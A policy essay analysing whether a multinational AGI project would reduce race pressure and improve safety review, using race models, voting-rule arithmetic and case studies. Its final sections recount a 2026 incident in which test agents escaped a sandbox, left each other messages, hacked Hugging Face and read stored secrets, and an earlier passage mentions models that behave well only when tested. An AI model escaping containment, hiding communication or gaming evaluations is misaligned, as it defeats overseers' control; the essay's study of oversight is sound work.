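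Safety also depends on which state is left outside. If the leader had merged with the third state instead, the second would still be 0.3 behind, so safety would stay at 0.375, or fall to 0.3 if the second state's enmity rose to 1. Adding friendly governments that have no frontier developers does little to extend the project's lead unless they contribute other resources, such as chips or money. At present, the leading American company's closest rivals include other American companies. A Western project that absorbed them all would remove several close competitors, and China would probably become the nearest rival.

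Catching up with the leader makes the race more dangerous even if the lagging states feel little enmity towards it. Suppose they are European democracies whose enmity towards an American leader is only 0.2. Safety after they pool their work is then 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. That is better than 0.125, but with enmity that low the original race would have been completely safe. Overtaking the leader wouldn't help at first either, because at a capability of 1.0 the pooled project would be only 0.1 ahead. The European and "bridge power" proposals may be worthwhile for other reasons, but not as a way to reduce race pressure.

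### One Western project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if the West merged its AGI efforts while China kept its own. It focuses mostly on an American project, but much of the reasoning also applies to an alliance. Merging would reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps not by much, since regulation could also restrain them. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict.

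The main argument for merging is that it would pool the computing power that Western companies now divide among several projects. The merged project could then use its longer lead to pause later, as in MacAskill's plan. The best time to pause would be when AI is between human level and superintelligence, because safety work is especially valuable then. In the example, if pooling raised the merged project's capability from 0.9 to 1.0, safety would be 0.5 even against an outsider with an enmity of 1.

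Forethought lists several things that could use up this lead. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer independent efforts might produce fewer new ideas. China might centralise its own development in response, and do it faster and better. It might also try to slow the West down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Model weights would probably be harder to steal from one project than from several, but China would have a stronger motive to try.

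Governments that founded a project to beat China might also find it politically harder to stop at the crucial time than separate companies would, even with a larger lead. The race model leaves this out because it assumes that the leader always uses its whole lead for safety. Suppose the merged project's lead allows a safety level of 0.5, but the project uses only half of that lead because a pause would look like throwing the race away. Its safety level would then be 0.25, which is lower than in the original race. It would have to use at least three-quarters of its lead to be as safe as the original race.

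Forethought's tentative best guess is that centralising Western AI development would intensify racing with China, though it calls the overall effect unclear. It says this guess could be wrong if China lacked the computing power to respond, or if the West centralised unusually efficiently. An alliance that included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would affect both conditions. It could restrict China's supply of chips more effectively than the United States could alone, but it would have to satisfy more governments, which would make it harder to act quickly.

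Overall, Forethought thinks centralising is probably harmful, mainly because it concentrates power. It has little confidence in this view, and thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

### Mutual restraint or a democratic lead

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race by a coalition of democracies would defeat its own purpose. They grant the two assumptions that they think motivate such a race: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about their own survival.

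An excluded government that believes this has a strong reason to stop the coalition before it finishes. If it can spy on the project, it may be able to keep up, which would erase the coalition's lead. If it can't, it may attack the data centres. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the coalition to avoid a serious risk of war. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The coalition might hide its progress, but the project would probably be too large to hide. Or the rival might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be close and the coalition would have no spare time for safety. They add that a decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve extremely quickly, which is also when people are most likely to lose control of it.

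They therefore think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, both sides get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual way, their printed table gives the 2 to the side that holds back, but the argument needs it to go to the side that races.)

Holding back can be the better choice even if the rival will probably race. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could survive fairly poor verification.

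Those who want a democratic lead can reply that the numbers are wrong. Katzke and Futerman quote the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says states with superintelligence will have "complete dominance over those who don't", and Amodei, who wants a coalition of democracies to achieve "robust military superiority". If Aschenbrenner and Amodei are right, holding back alone could be far worse than a race. If holding back alone is worth −20 instead of 0, a government should hold back only if it is more than 72% confident that its rival will too. If winning alone is worth more than 10, the government should race even if its rival is certain to hold back.

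Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which racing is rational. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control (an enmity of 1 in the race model), so it builds. If an agreement reduced the 20% to 5%, it would prefer to wait.

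A lot depends on verification. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about it because superintelligence would currently require enormous data centres that other states could see. They admit that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less computing power.

Their assumption that governments understand the danger also looks doubtful. At a November summit, Trump described superintelligence as almost entirely good, with some bad elements that need careful handling, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. A leader who believes this won't think mutual restraint is worth ten times as much as a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it, such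 as by attacking data centres. But their disbelief also removes the shared fear that would make restraint attractive.

Others question whether a decisive advantage is possible, or whether a fast race is so dangerous. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even AGI would be unlikely to let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. If he is right, the excluded state has less reason to attack and the coalition has less reason to hurry. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when states can't tell how capable their rivals are, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. A secretive coalition would speed up development without making it more transparent. Brundage replies to Kreps, in effect, that speed makes developers cut corners. They are partly talking about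 different dangers, since Kreps is mainly concerned with war.

Katzke and Futerman object to racing against an excluded power, so none of this is an argument against a project that includes China. They note that some advocates of cooperation would go as far as a single international project.

### How China responded to the San Francisco Declaration

There is some recent evidence of how China responds to being left out. On 15 November 2026, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), covers the supply chains behind AI but does not create a joint AI developer. The signatories agree to protect sensitive technologies from theft, and to keep infrastructure such as ports and energy systems out of hostile control.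 They also plan working groups, whose proposed subjects include innovation policy, the use of AI in key industries, and security.

The membership of the agreement to secure AI supply chains resembles that of a possible AGI coalition. Five of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan signed it, and News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that two more, Germany and the Netherlands, were expected to follow a week later.

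The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA (2026). But this was a standard position. Global Times' *China opposes drawing ideological lines, imposing technological blockades in AI development* (2026) quotes another spokesperson making much the same objection in July.

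The two governments kept talking after the declaration. Trump and Xi met four days after the signing, and Xi said they should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

China responded more sharply to new American limits on chips. On 16 November, Washington tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. One week of diplomacy is limited evidence, but outsiders may care more about what a coalition denies them than about its existence. An AGI project that also enforced a worldwide training limit would deny them much more than the declaration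 did.

China also has its own coalition, the World AI Cooperation Organisation. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026, and it had 38 members a month later, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). Pax Silica, the American initiative behind the San Francisco Declaration, grew from seven signatories in December 2025 to 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026). China's premier had proposed the organisation a year before its founding, several months before Pax Silica began, so rivalry between the two countries probably explains both coalitions, rather than one being a response to the other.

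CNA's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* describes a draft American letter warning 35 governments that they can't belong to both Pax Silica and conflicting initiatives. Kazakhstan, which may become an important source of critical minerals, was the only country known to have joined both.

Neither bloc is building frontier AI as a joint project. If China's bloc did, many of its members would have little research to contribute, though some could supply minerals, energy or sites for data centres. In the race model, their contributions would matter only if they brought China closer to the leader.

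### Rivalry among the members

Governments remain rivals after they join a project. The chip rule of 16 November requires licences for shipments to Singapore, which had signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before. The rule targeted Chinese companies, but it shows that a government can sign a declaration with a partner and still restrict exports to that partner.

The project's own teams may also race each other, as Forethought notes briefly. MacAskill's plan would allow the project to hire several companies. If the directors give the next large training run to whichever team has the most capable model, each team has a reason to skimp on safety tests. The directors could remove that incentive by counting a result only once the model has passed those tests. They could impose this rule on their own teams much more easily than a government could impose it on foreign companies, which is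 an advantage of joint ownership.

Members will also want a share of the work. The European Space Agency places contracts in each member state roughly in proportion to what that state pays in. This keeps governments willing to pay, but the best supplier may be in another country. In an AI project, each member might want its own data centre or research group. If dividing the work this way lowers the merged project's capability from 0.9 to 0.8, its lead over the excluded state falls from 0.4 to 0.3. With enmity still at 0.8, safety returns to 0.375, its level before the merger.

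Some members might also keep a secret national programme, in case the project fails or another member takes it over. If nine members each had an independent 5% chance of doing this, the chance that at least one did would be 37%. If only three had the chips and researchers to make it work, the chance would be 14%. Merely suspecting that another member has a secret programme may be enough to make members start their own. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a member with access to the project's methods could avoid many expensive mistakes and might need less computing power than an outsider.

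A member could also leave, or its partners could push it out. British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project, but the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain. Britain then built its own bomb, using some of what it had learned from the wartime partnership, and tested it in 1952.

In the race model, a break-up can be worse than never merging. Suppose the first and second states merge, and the second later leaves with enough knowledge to raise its own capability from 0.6 to 0.8. The leader is then only 0.1 ahead, and safety is 0.125, compared with 0.5 while the merger lasts and 0.375 if the states never merge. The merger therefore improves safety on average only if the chance of such a break-up is below one in three.

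Splitting the encrypted model weights among the founders, as MacAskill proposes, might stop a member from leaving with a working system, but its researchers would still take home what they had learned. Strict limits on who learns what would reduce this risk but make it harder for members to check each other's work.

### When no competitor is watching

Competitors sometimes make each other safer. Forethought points out that they have reasons to examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. A single project would leave fewer outsiders with both the expertise to find its faults and a motive to expose them. An excluded rival would still have the motive, but it would lack access to the project's unreleased models, and the members could dismiss its accusations as propaganda.

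How much would be lost depends on the type of fault. Customers may switch to a rival over failures they notice, such as an AI agent that deletes their files. Competition probably puts much less pressure on companies to fix a rare fault that could cause a catastrophe, because customers might never see any sign of it, and a company that spent a year fixing it would have little to show them. Loss of control, the main reason for wanting a joint project, seems closer to the second type.

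A project could try to recreate some of this scrutiny by paying one team to find faults in another's models. Forethought suggests a more independent arrangement, in which the central project only pretrains models and tests their safety. The project would have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Those companies would have technical staff, customers, and a reason to complain about a defective model. But the project would share its models because of a policy rather than to keep up with a competitor, so its owners could decide to stop.

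Forethought also suggests leaving several developers in place and requiring a central body's approval before any of them trains a significantly more capable system. The developers could still look for faults in each other's work, and the central body could stop them from racing past an agreed limit.

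## Whether more governments checking means fewer dangerous decisions

Supporters of shared control also expect it to improve judgments about whether a new model is safe enough to train further or release. Reviewers from several governments might catch a danger that one government's reviewers would miss. One government may be in a hurry, and another may have no engineers who have seen a particular kind of failure, but it is unlikely that all of them would make the same mistake about the same model.

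The claim that checks by more governments lead to fewer dangerous decisions assumes that reviewers make different mistakes. It also assumes that a reviewer who notices a danger can stop the work, but whether they can depends on the voting rule.

### How many objections it takes to stop

Reviewers sometimes approve bad proposals and reject good ones. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, argued that an organisation's structure affects how these errors combine. Suppose two reviewers, working independently, each miss 30% of dangerous systems and raise a false alarm about 10% of safe ones. If both must approve a system, the project approves 9% of dangerous systems (0.3 × 0.3) and stops 19% of safe ones. If either can approve it alone, the project approves 51% of dangerous systems and stops 1% of safe ones.

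Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give a formula for groups of any size. Suppose there are n reviewers, each approves a system with probability p, and the project proceeds if at least k of them approve. The chance that it proceeds is the sum of

C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

for every j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers out of n. If there are five reviewers and three objections stop the work, an unsafe system needs three approvals to get through. Each reviewer approves it with probability 0.3, so the chance is 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163, or about 16%. The other rules give these results:

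| Objections required to stop | Missed dangers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 0.2% | 41% |
| Two of five | 3.1% | 8.1% |
| Three of five | 16% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 47% | 0.05% |
| All five | 83% | 0.001% |
| One reviewer alone | 30% | 10% |

If it takes two or three objections to stop the work, five reviewers miss fewer dangers than one reviewer and also stop fewer safe systems. If one objection is enough, they catch nearly every danger but also stop two out of every five safe systems. If all five have to object, they are almost three times as likely as a single reviewer to miss a danger.

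The best rule depends on how common unsafe systems are and how bad it is to miss one. If one system in ten is unsafe, stopping at one objection is the best of these rules when a missed danger is more than about 104 times as bad as a false alarm. Requiring two objections is better when a missed danger is between about 5 and 104 times as bad. If only one system in a hundred is unsafe, the threshold for stopping at one objection rises to about 1,100 times. A loss of control that killed millions of people would be far above both thresholds, so the case for letting one reviewer stop the work is strong for catastrophic dangers, but it is much weaker for ordinary defects.

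A one-objection rule would be hard to live with, though. With one unsafe system in ten, about 79% of stops would be false alarms, and members who had sat through a dozen of them might be reluctant to respect the next. One remedy is to make the first stop temporary. If any objection led to a second review with fresh tests, and work stopped for good only if someone objected again, the project would miss about 0.5% of dangers and stop 17% of safe systems. (This assumes that errors in the second review are unrelated to errors in the first, which is optimistic.)

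A one-objection rule would stop more safe systems as membership grows. It would stop 61% of them with nine reviewers, as many as the founders in MacAskill's plan, and 88% with twenty. Sah and Stiglitz find that a larger committee should require more approvals, but that the number required should grow by less than the committee does. A project that starts with five members and a one-objection rule should therefore expect to revise the rule as it adds members, though its most cautious members may resist the change.

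Sah and Stiglitz also describe a "polyarchy", in which a proposal goes ahead as soon as any one unit approves it. Competing AI companies are a fair example. If five companies are each about to build the same kind of unsafe system, and each relies on one reviewer who misses 30% of dangers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 83%. This is probably the best argument for shared review, because a single project would replace five separate chances to make the mistake with one joint decision. But the argument holds only if the project has no serious rival. If one outside developer could build the same system and also missed 30% of dangers, the chance that somebody would build it is about 30%, even if any one member's objection could stop the shared project.

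### When reviewers share a blind spot

These figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. Suppose a flaw in the tests hides 20% of dangers from all of them. If each reviewer also independently misses 12.5% of the rest, each still misses 30% overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3). But under a one-objection rule, five reviewers together miss 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125⁵, or about 20% of dangers, compared with 0.2% if all their mistakes were independent.

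Adding more reviewers with the same flaw would not help, since even a hundred would miss that 20% of dangers. Two truly independent reviewers would miss only 9%. Replacing just one of the five with a reviewer who misses 30% of all dangers but doesn't share the flaw would reduce the share missed by the whole group from 20% to 6%.

A shared flaw also weakens the case for a strict voting rule, where one objection is enough. Requiring two objections raises missed dangers only from 20.0% to 20.1% and cuts false alarms from 41% to 8.1%. The strict rule was valuable because somebody nearly always noticed the danger, but it doesn't help with dangers that the shared flaw hides from everybody.

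Governments in a joint project could easily make the same mistakes. They would probably use the same test data, so they would all miss a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for. A model that detected tests and behaved well during them might pass every government's tests if those tests were similar. Small members might also rely on the strongest member's experts. For example, a finance ministry that can't check a technical report may ask the people who wrote it whether it is right. And every member would have money and prestige invested in the project's success, which would bias their judgments in the same direction.

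As a result, agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If one system in ten is unsafe and five independent reviewers all approve a system, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 1 in 2,200. With the shared flaw, the chance is about 1 in 28. A system that draws exactly one objection is actually much safer than one that draws none, with about a 1 in 3,500 chance of being unsafe. When the tests work, most reviewers notice a danger, so a lone objection is nearly always a false alarm. When the tests don't work, nobody objects at all. (This would change if reviewers' false alarms were also related.)

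*When Consensus Acquits* reaches a similar conclusion about courts whose judges may be under the same outside influence. Judges under such influence are hardest to tell from honest ones when they all agree, so the best rule can be to acquit a defendant whom every judge wants to convict, as the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, did. An AI project could hardly reject a system because every reviewer approved it, but it could treat unanimous approval as a reason to check whether its tests work, for example by secretly planting a known fault in a model and seeing whether anyone finds it.

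### Whether reviewers make each other careless

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could make the facilities less secure. Norman (2004) summarises his reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less*. A single event can defeat several safeguards at once, as when an accident on a DC-10 airliner destroyed the part that held all three of its supposedly redundant hydraulic lines. People also check less thoroughly when they know that others are checking, which Sagan calls "social shirking", and take more risks when they feel protected, which he calls "overcompensation".

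Norman's example of shirking is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman guesses that the large number of reviewers contributed to the failure, but they might all have worked carefully from the same faulty information, in which case the cause was a shared flaw rather than shirking. He adds a danger of his own, that dedicated employees will bypass safety measures that slow their work. In a joint project, engineers might split a large training run into several smaller ones that didn't need approval.

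How much harm shirking does depends heavily on its form. According to Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Sagan's illustration starts with a guard who is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Six guards are then completely useless. Bunn finds it more plausible that each addition would reduce effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level. Applied to reviewers who would each catch 70% of dangers alone, the versions look like this:

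| Effect of each added reviewer on the others | Dangers each of five reviewers catches | Missed dangers if one objection stops work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.2% |
| 5% less effective | 57% | 1.5% |
| 15% less effective | 37% | 10% |
| 15 percentage points less effective | 10% | 59% |

Five otherwise independent reviewers would be no better than one only if each became so slack that they missed 79% of dangers instead of 30%. Shirking on that scale seems unlikely among professionals who know their names will be on the report. Overcompensation is a more serious problem when combined with a shared flaw. Suppose developers become bolder because they know five governments will check their work, and 15% of the systems they submit are unsafe instead of 10%. If the reviewers share a flaw and together miss 20% of dangers, 3% of all submitted systems will be unsafe and get through, the same share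 as with one reviewer and the more cautious developers.

Bunn says no public data exist on the size of these effects. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system as it gained guards. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but they depend on the simulation's assumptions about behaviour. Bunn also points out that having more people can make each of them more effective. Guards who would run away from a fight they expected to lose may stay if they have enough colleagues. Similarly, a reviewer from a small country might be more willing to object if reviewers from larger countries were likely to back her.

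Bunn suggests comparing guard forces of different sizes in the exercises that American nuclear facilities hold, where mock attackers try to get past the guards. A joint project could run a similar test by planting faults in models, giving some models to one team and others to five, and seeing whether five teams find enough additional faults to justify the extra work.

### Voting against one's own evidence

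The political economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer identified another problem, which can occur even when every reviewer is careful. Their example was a jury that has to be unanimous to convict. One juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others have voted to convict. But if all the others think the defendant is guilty, he probably is, so a juror has a reason to ignore his own doubts.

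The same reasoning applies when every reviewer has to approve an AI system. Suppose again that one system in ten is unsafe, and that a reviewer gets a worrying test result. Based on that result alone, the system has a 44% chance of being unsafe. But her objection changes the outcome only if the other four reviewers have approved the system, and in that case the chance is only about 1%. She may therefore approve a system she would have stopped as the only reviewer.

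This matters less for the worst dangers. If the reviewers consider a missed danger more than 104 times as bad as a false alarm, a 1% chance of danger is enough to justify an objection, and they should act on every worrying result. If they consider it only ten times as bad, each reviewer does best, given what the others do, by ignoring about 37% of worrying results. The project would then miss 5.6% of dangers, rather than the 0.2% it would miss if they acted on every worrying result, and would still stop 28% of safe systems. The same reviewers would miss fewer dangers and stop fewer safe systems if they objected whenever their results were worrying and the rule required two objections to stop a system. A government that counts only its own losses, or is impatient for results, may well consider a missed danger closer to ten times as bad as a false alarm than to 104.

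Sah and Stiglitz also considered strategic reviewers, and found that such reviewers would follow their own evidence under fairly mild conditions, which the reviewers discussed here meet. However, Sah and Stiglitz only compared following the evidence with doing the opposite, and left out the option of approving a system whatever the tests showed.

People sometimes vote as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) gave groups of three or six participants a jury-like decision. Under a unanimity rule, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private information pointed to innocence. The theory predicted individual votes better than the groups' final decisions. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2014) defends the unanimity rule on the grounds that real jurors can talk to each other and that a divided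 jury can end in a mistrial instead of an acquittal.

Both features would be easy to copy. Reviewers could share their test results before voting, so nobody had to guess what the others had seen, and a divided vote could lead to more testing. But sharing results too early would make the reviewers less independent, because the first confident report might influence all the others. It would be better for each team to write down its findings before reading everyone else's.

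### The collider and the space station

In 2008, CERN was about to start the Large Hadron Collider, its most powerful particle accelerator. Some people feared that the collisions might create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth, or particles called strangelets that could convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. Representatives of 20 European governments sat on CERN's governing council, so the collider was under shared international control.

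The 20 governments did not each carry out their own safety review. The main safety report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), had five authors, four from CERN's own theory division and one from a Russian institute. It confirmed an earlier finding that the collisions presented no danger. The council's president then asked CERN's own Scientific Policy Committee for an independent opinion. In the committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, a panel of five physicists fully endorsed the conclusions. The strongest new argument about black holes came from a separate paper, and one of its two authors, Michelangelo Mangano, had also co-written the safety report.

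The governments relied mostly on a small group of physicists, many of whom worked for CERN, which wanted to run the machine. CERN was therefore open to the criticism that it had reviewed itself. This arrangement produces shared mistakes, however many governments sit on the council.

But the physicists had very good evidence, which anyone with the right training could check without trusting CERN. Cosmic rays hit the Earth at energies at least as high as the collider's. According to the committee's report, the Earth has already received about 100,000 times as many such collisions as the collider would produce in its lifetime. For black holes, the physicists made worst-case assumptions and showed that certain white dwarf stars could not have survived as long as they have if the danger were real. CERN said leading peer-reviewed journals had accepted the papers.

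A new AI model has no comparable record of natural experiments over billions of years, so its reviewers have to rely much more on tests that they or the developer designed. This makes the reviewers' independence more important than it was at CERN. The collider's safe operation since then doesn't show that its reviewers would have caught a real danger, because there apparently was none.

The International Space Station is a better example of partners who reached separate judgments. A small tunnel in its Russian segment has leaked air since 2019. In November 2024, Bob Cabana, the chair of a NASA advisory committee on the station, said that Russian engineers mainly blamed metal fatigue from tiny vibrations and considered continued operation safe. NASA's engineers suspected several causes and worried about a catastrophic failure, and neither side could convince the other.

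The disagreement did some good by prompting the crew to take precautions. They kept the tunnel closed when they weren't using it, and when they opened it, they shut a hatch between the Russian and American segments. But NASA's inspector general had reported that September that the two agencies had not agreed on how fast a leak would be too fast. Two independent reviewers had reached different conclusions, and no rule determined what to do next, so the station kept operating by default. The case can't show whether Russia missed a danger or NASA raised a false alarm, but it suggests that partners should agree on a threshold before a leak occurs.

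### Checking without owning

Several governments can also take part in outside inspection. In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before their release. Each institute could learn from the other's methods and compare results. However, the companies still decided whether to release the models, and two institutes that adopt the same methods will tend to miss the same problems.

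Outside inspectors also need access to models, and Britain's institute temporarily lost some of its access in 2026. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (12 October 2026) cites a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release, but later reversed the request. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that the request had led Anthropic to stop British officials from reviewing its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, and that the reversal followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

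A government that owned part of the developer would have been harder to shut out, especially if a treaty guaranteed it access to every model. But ownership is not the only way to guarantee access. The United States could pass a law that required developers to admit British inspectors, or Britain could refuse to allow the sale of models that its institute had not tested. (The second option would give Britain much less influence over a model that the developer used only internally.)

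Outsiders can also investigate failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research later published reports on the attack. Such reports can help developers prevent the next failure, but they don't show that outside inspectors would have stopped this one. To do that, inspectors would have needed to see the system beforehand and have the power to make the developer wait.

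A single government could also create a body with the power to block dangerous decisions. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project run by the United States alone. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or block important decisions, such as training a new model or giving it wider permissions. A team separate from the people managing the risks would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each stage. Employees could dissent through a representative who kept them anonymous, and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. Developers would have to report a worrying capability well before it reached the level that required a pause, so a warning could lead to an investigation without stopping the project. However, a president who controlled the project might find it easier to replace the board than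 to remove allied governments that shared control.

Whether outside inspection can match shared control depends partly on how often the developer obeys the inspector. Suppose one internal reviewer and one outside inspector check a developer's systems. They make independent mistakes, and each misses 30% of dangers and raises a false alarm about 10% of safe systems. If the developer always obeys the inspector, 9% of dangers get through. If it obeys half the time, 19.5% get through. That is about as good as five governments with the shared flaw and a one-objection rule, and it stops only 14.5% of safe systems instead of 41%. If the developer never obeys the inspector, 30% of dangers get through.

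So a single inspector with different tests, no stake in the project and moderate power could be as useful a check as a committee of five owners. The two arrangements also work well together, and a joint project would especially need outside inspection because all its owners would benefit from its success. But inspectors might be hard to find if the project included every leading AI power, since most of the governments with strong AI institutes would then be owners. The founding treaty could reserve the role for states and scientists outside the project, and give them access before the members had results they wanted to keep private.

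## Slow committees and urgent decisions

An objection helps only if it takes effect in time. Critics expect a joint project to be slow because several governments need longer to agree than one company's managers do. They are probably right, but how much the slowness matters depends on what is delayed.

### Three kinds of delay

A committee may be slow to approve a risky step, such as training a larger model or releasing one. The delay can protect people if somebody uses it to look for dangers. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of containing a dangerous fault, and each week of testing has a 10% chance of finding the fault if it exists. Six weeks of testing would reduce the chance of going ahead with a faulty model from 10% to 5.3% (0.1 × 0.9⁶), while six weeks of waiting without testing would leave it at 10%.

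A committee may also be slow to stop something that is already going wrong. Suppose an AI system has escaped its restrictions and has a 2% chance each hour of doing irreversible damage. The chance of such damage is 2% if the project stops the system after one hour, 23% after 13 hours, and 62% after two days.

Finally, a committee may be slow at everyday work, such as hiring, buying chips and giving researchers access to data. These delays shorten the project's lead, though they aren't dangerous in themselves. In the race model, the merged project had a capability of 0.9 and its rival 0.5. If delays reduce the project's capability to 0.7, safety (the lead divided by enmity) falls from 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which is lower than the 0.375 before the merger.

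Small delays add up when other work has to wait for them. If 20 decisions a year each take a week longer than they would in a company, and each one holds up the next, the project loses 20 weeks. That is more than three times as long as the six-week pause Anthropic announced in November, and it would use up most of a six-month lead without making anything safer.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei's warning that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed down will overtake them. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. It would therefore be hard to judge how much everyday delay a joint project could allow.

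The members can use different voting rules for different decisions. Under the plan MacAskill describes in a Forethought note, the American majority could make most decisions alone, but deploying a model would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The leadership of every founding member would also have access to kill switches in the project's data centres.

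This would make everyday work and shutdowns quick and releases slow, which is roughly the right pattern, but it has some gaps. Starting a larger training run is also risky, yet a simple majority could approve it unless the project's safety policy said otherwise. The draft treaty also lists the timing of deployment as a major decision but doesn't specify whether withdrawing a model counts as one. If it does, the members would need a two-thirds majority to withdraw a dangerous model, or would have to shut down whole data centres instead. MacAskill proposed the switches to stop the United States from seizing the project, so he may not have designed them with accidents in mind.

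### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is some of the best evidence of how quickly people may need to act. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The agents got out through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and then broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them with the test. OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* give these dates:

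| Date (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After Artifactory crashes, responders discover the takeover and rebuild the service |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service |
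| 11 July | Agents run their first command on Hugging Face's systems, at 16:07 |
| 12 July | Less than 13 hours later, they have administrator-level access to several groups of machines |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives another alert at 12:03 and begins stopping the tests at 17:37 |
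| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins wider containment |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of research models mainly responsible |

A committee that needed a day to assemble would have been far too slow to limit the damage from the agents' break-in. The daily totals Dubach cites add up to 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, or about one every 20 seconds. The agents broke in on a Saturday, and the three alerts in OpenAI's account came on a Saturday and two Sundays. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

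But OpenAI was also slow, even without a committee of governments. It first moved to stop the tests more than eight days after the agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's systems, and by then Hugging Face had ended the attack itself. Even after an alert on 19 July, OpenAI took five and a half hours to act. In the meantime, the agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets in OpenAI's own systems and took control of the machine running their software.

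The main causes were missed warnings and poor communication. In late May, one team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't understand how significant the messages were. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that it could have responded faster to some early signals. It asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Evidence about the 27 June decision and the response after 19 July therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

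The case supports restarting tests slowly as well as stopping them quickly. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over Artifactory, and the agents were online again within about a day. A joint project that needed its members' consent to resume would probably have kept the tests off for longer, and somebody might have used the time to work out what the messages meant.

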